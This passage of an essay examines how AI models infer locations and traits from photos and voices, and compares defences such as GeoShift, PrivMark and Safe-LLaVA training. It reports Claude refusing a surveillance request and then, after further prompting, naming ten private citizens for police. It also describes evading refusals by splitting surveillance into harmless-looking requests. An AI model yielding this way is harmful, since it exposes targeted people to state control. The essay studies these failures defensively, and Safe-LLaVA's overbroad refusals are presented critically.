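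These cases are weaker evidence about photos and voices because they mostly involved written posts and software development. A surveillance platform in Mali could recognise callers by voice across different SIM cards, but Claude helped write the software and did not analyse the calls. The claim that models make it easy to find people from pictures is therefore still based on tests.

Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable and writes that they "aren't typical misuse", so they provide little evidence of how common such operations are. It also doesn't measure how much the same offices would have achieved without AI. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits the second step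 of the argument. But if the cost argument is right, governments will also scrutinize people who were never worth an analyst's time before. There is less evidence for this, though the Chinese targets do include private citizens.

All the surveillance cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Restricting only Anthropic's most capable models would have prevented none of them.

### Sending a transcript instead of a voice

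The simplest control is to give a model less information. In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. A PDF reader, for example, does not need access to the microphone. He and colleagues want developers to apply this principle to audio models. An assistant that carries out spoken commands needs only the words, so a cascaded system that passes a transcript to the model is enough.

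Where a transcript is enough, this control is stronger than any refusal, because a language model that never receives a speaker's pitch or tremor cannot infer anything from them, silently or openly. It may also sacrifice little performance. In Billa's comparison, the strongest cascade recognised emotions in television dialogue better than the open end-to-end models did. He and colleagues point out that no one has systematically measured how much each practical use gains from direct access to the sound. Developers could do so by running the same tasks with and without that access.

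A pronunciation tutor is a harder case because it must distinguish vowels, though it doesn't need to recognise the speaker. He et al. (2025) suggest altering features such as pitch and formants (resonances of the vocal tract). But formants also distinguish one vowel from another, so a filter that removed them would remove information the tutor needs to correct pronunciation. Another suggestion is to anonymise the voices in training recordings so that a model never learns which voice belongs to which name. Researchers have developed voice anonymisation for other purposes, but its use with audio language models was still unexplored when He et al. wrote.

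Pictures have no good equivalent of a transcript, because a written description loses details that most visual tasks need. Blurring faces is a cruder option that leaves the background, such as a street, visible. According to a report cited by He and colleagues, GPT-4V received images with the faces already blurred.

Least privilege also depends on the goodwill of whoever builds the system. It protects customers when a company wants to know less about them, but it does not stop someone who wants the whole recording in order to profile strangers.

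### Photos that point somewhere else

People who post photos can protect themselves without waiting for a developer to act. Shi and colleagues (not the group behind Vclip) first measured how accurately models can locate photos. They assembled 525 outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Asked directly for the location, GPT-5-mini placed 8% of the photos within a kilometre. They then built an attack called GeoTrace, which has the model list the visible clues, then use web searches to narrow the location from country to street. With GeoTrace, GPT-5-mini placed 17% of the photos within a kilometre and Gemini 3 Flash placed 26%.

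The GeoShift defence plants false clues in a photo. A model picks a false location with a similar climate, terrain and building density, and plans about three small edits that point to it, which an image editor then makes. In a photo of a ship in San Diego, GeoShift renamed the ship from *Surprise* to *Endeavour*, changed "California" to "Australia" on a sign, replaced the American flag and added a faint watermark naming Sydney. The attacking model placed the photo in Sydney.

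| Protection | GPT-5-mini within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Faint watermark naming a false place | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing the revealing clues | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Asking an image generator to move the scene | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

GeoShift reduced the share of photos that Gemini 3 Flash located to within a kilometre from 25.7% to 3.8%, and raised the model's median error from 9 km to 1,156 km. Protecting a photo cost about six cents, less than attacking it.

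Removing clues barely affected whether the model found the right city, which fits the earlier test on Korean street scenes with hidden text. Most of GeoShift's protection comes from the false clues, which mislead friends as well as strangers. An edited photo is also useless as evidence of where something happened. The false location is a real place, so a stalker who believes the photo may go looking for his victim among people who have nothing to do with her.

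An attacker can adapt as well. When Shi and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash name three places instead of one, at least one guess was within a kilometre of the true location for 9% of the protected photos. In 65% of the cases where GeoShift failed, the attacking model had detected contradictions among the clues. More capable models would presumably do so more often, and both attacking models here were small and cheap. Several photos of the same home are harder to protect than one, because edits that point to different cities reveal that the photos were altered. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing one false location for all of them, but that does not cover old photos or those the neighbours post.

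Another kind of protection changes many pixels slightly, in a way that disturbs the model but that people hardly notice. *PrivMark* uses it to stop models from mentioning a person's age, sex or race. The researchers compared a model's internal vectors for descriptions with and without such details, and took the average difference as a direction v. They then searched for a change δ to the photo that shifts the model's vectors by Δh in that direction:

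maximise cos(Δh, v), with no pixel changing by more than ε

They did the same for a second direction, which makes the model refuse direct questions. On the three models they had optimised the photos for, mentions of these traits fell by 60%, 69% and 86%. With the altered photos, the models also gave a fifth to a quarter fewer correct answers to unrelated questions.

The protection carried over poorly to commercial models. It reduced such mentions by 20–26% in GPT-4o, compared with 13% for random noise of the same strength, and by only 6% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers warn that describing PrivMark to users as a privacy guarantee would overstate their results.

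Pixel changes designed to hide location may hold up better. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that, in tests with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, its changes withstood common image transformations and still gave substantial protection after software had tried to remove them. *GeoCloak* (2026) combines edited clues with pixel changes and resisted several types of attack. With all these methods, however, owners cannot update the protection on a photo once someone has copied it, while the models that analyse it keep improving.

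### Training a model not to mention age or race

Developers can also change the model. Kim, Sirnam and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-LLaVA*, examined the training data of LLaVA, a widely used open vision-language model, and found more than 400,000 references to gender and tens of thousands to age. They had GPT-4o replace the answer with a refusal wherever a question asked about someone's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. Where an answer merely mentioned one of these traits, GPT-4o made the wording neutral, so that "a young Asian man is reading a book" became "a person is reading a book". They then trained one version of the model on the original data and another on the cleaned data.

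| Behaviour of the 7-billion-parameter model | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that mention none of the five traits | 6% | 92% |
| Direct questions refused | 10% | 99% |
| Direct questions refused when told not to refuse | 7% | 96% |

Instructions alone achieved far less. The supplement to *Safe-LLaVA* reports that the standard version of LLaVA-1.5 refused only 2–7% of the questions when told to keep such details private.

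General benchmarks don't measure the main loss of usefulness. Kim and colleagues report no overall drop on these benchmarks, and on versions without people in them, scores fell by less than a point or rose by up to three and a half. But a blind user who asks whether the person at the door is a child will now get a refusal, which the researchers' own test counts as a success. "The woman on the left" is also often the most natural way to say which person one means.

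The training changed what the model says about people, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether its internal vectors still indicate a person's age or race. The vectors probably do, since simple classifiers easily extracted such traits from other models. Someone who downloads the model could attach a classifier or retrain it on ordinary captions. The cleaning was also incomplete, as a manual check of 500 examples found that GPT-4o had correctly fixed 132 of the 146 that contained such details.

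### Refusals, classifiers and accounts

Refusals are the simplest control to apply and the easiest to get around. GPT-4o refused every direct question in the *Safe-LLaVA* test, yet 64% of its general descriptions mentioned at least one of the five traits. Anthropic reports that in one of the Chinese cases, Claude refused to write a weekly report on threats to "stability", but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. Two Iranian units ran into refusals when they openly asked for profiles of people, but many of their requests for surveillance software succeeded.

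A model usually decides whether to refuse one request at a time, and surveillance can easily be split into requests that look harmless, such as translating a message, fixing some code or summarising a post. Companies therefore also use classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers. When misuse is rare, most of their alarms can be false. If 100 of every million requests to identify where a photo was taken come from stalkers, a classifier that catches 90% of those requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block 90 requests from stalkers and 9,999 from innocent users.

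Patterns across a whole account are more informative than single requests. Few people have an innocent reason to submit thousands of strangers' posts in batches of 25, and Anthropic now looks for the behaviour it observed in these operations. Checking for such patterns works best against bulk surveillance, because someone who wants to find one woman may need to ask only once.

Companies can also restrict who gets access, as ByteDance did with its digital doubles. A chatbot could give everyone the city where a photo was taken and reserve street-level answers for verified newsrooms or rescue services. But determined users get past such checks. Anthropic's rules on which countries may use Claude did not keep out the Iranian units, and it banned 16 accounts belonging to them partly for breaking those rules.

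### Objections to controlling the skill

Working out where a photo was taken relies largely on ordinary knowledge of the world. Anthropic thinks its Mythos models are better at this than Opus because they have more knowledge and better vision. A developer would have to remove much of a model's knowledge of Lisbon to prevent it from recognising a street there.

Unlearning methods are designed to make a model forget selected things. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success with objects and the identities of faces, but developers have to write out the target words and their synonyms by hand. They can list the names of people to forget, but not every bollard, roof and tree that might reveal which street a photo shows. He et al. add that unlearning often leaves the underlying information in the model. Even complete removal might not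 last, because users can supply some of the skill themselves. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, Yang (2026) guides a model with written rules taken from human experts' explanations.

This objection rules out deleting the skill but not the other controls, because a model that can identify the street can still answer with only the city.

Many people also need these inferences. Blind people want to know who is in front of them, journalists have to establish where a video was filmed, and doctors look for signs of illness in faces and voices. Access rules can accommodate newsrooms and clinics, which can prove their status and buy specialised tools. They suit blind users less well, because blind users mostly rely on general products. If they had to register, they would have to prove a disability to learn what everyone else in the room can see. Controls are easier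 to justify for inferences that go beyond what a bystander would notice, such as a home address. By that standard, Safe-LLaVA's refusals are too broad.

Open-weight models are the most serious difficulty, since Kimi K3 is already nearly as good as Opus 5 at locating photos to within a kilometre. Klein told Axios that some operators had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards caused them too much trouble. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and compiles dossiers on their users without a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models and continued to operate.

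If the expense and effort of inferring personal details protected people before, making it harder again protects some of them, even if the capability remains available. An angry man who could get an address from the chatbot on his phone might not bother to rent a server and install a model if the chatbot refused. This protection lasts only until someone turns an open-weight model into a convenient app, and it never applied to intelligence services. Protecting the photos themselves is more useful here because it does not depend on whose model the attacker runs, though it may work less well on some models than on others.

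Finally, the harm is usually spread over many people and falls below the catastrophe thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. This is a good reason not to delay the release of a model that can guess where photos were taken, but it doesn't justify leaving the skill uncontrolled, because companies routinely fix product defects that injure people one at a time. The harm is also not always thinly spread, as the system in Mali covers most of the country's phone users.

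### One photo under both approaches

A woman leaves a violent partner and moves to another city. She posts a picture of the plants on her new balcony in an online gardening group. Her former partner copies it and asks a chatbot for the address.

| | As a privacy problem | As a capability-control problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The company that answers him, and the man himself if the law covers private users | The developer, and the company that runs the service |
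| When | When he asks; afterwards, if she complains | Before release, and again when he asks |
| What counts as success | He does not learn her address, while people with a good reason still can | The service rarely gives a precise location for photos of homes, whoever asks |

Both approaches require the chatbot to withhold the address, though they differ in other cases. If he instead hires a detective who happens to recognise the street, he wrongs her just as much, but no control on models would have prevented it.

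Now suppose she asks the model herself, before posting the picture, whether it would reveal where she lives. She is asking about her own home, so there is no privacy problem, but a model with a strict limit on this skill would refuse her too. The limit would also disable tools like GeoShift, which need a model that can identify which clues point to a place. Shi and colleagues suggest that even a tool that only warns people about risky photos would be useful.

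To tell the two apart, the company would have to know who is asking and why. It could demand identity documents, keep a history of requests and look for suspicious patterns. Such records are valuable against state surveillance, and Anthropic shares identifiers of the accounts it bans with other companies and the authorities where it considers this appropriate. But applying the same measures to everyone who asks about a photo would create a large collection of sensitive data. The company therefore has to decide how much privacy to give up for better capability control.

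Some measures avoid this choice. A chatbot could name only the city for any photo that seems to show a private home, without checking who is asking. It could also tell the user that the picture is detailed enough to identify the street, without naming it. This would tell the woman what she needs to know without giving the man the address.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by using privacy norms to decide which answers are wrongful, then testing for those answers before release. For example, it might collect 1,000 photos of homes from consenting residents and require that the product locate no more than 2% of them to within a kilometre. With that many photos, the margin of error at 2% is about one percentage point. The developer would also have to measure how often the product refuses journalists and people asking about public places, since a model that refused everything would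 pass the first test.

None of this restrains the man if he runs an open-weight model at home. Pursuing him through the courts takes time, and by then he may have found her. She can still control the photo, but only if she edits it before posting it and he has no older one.
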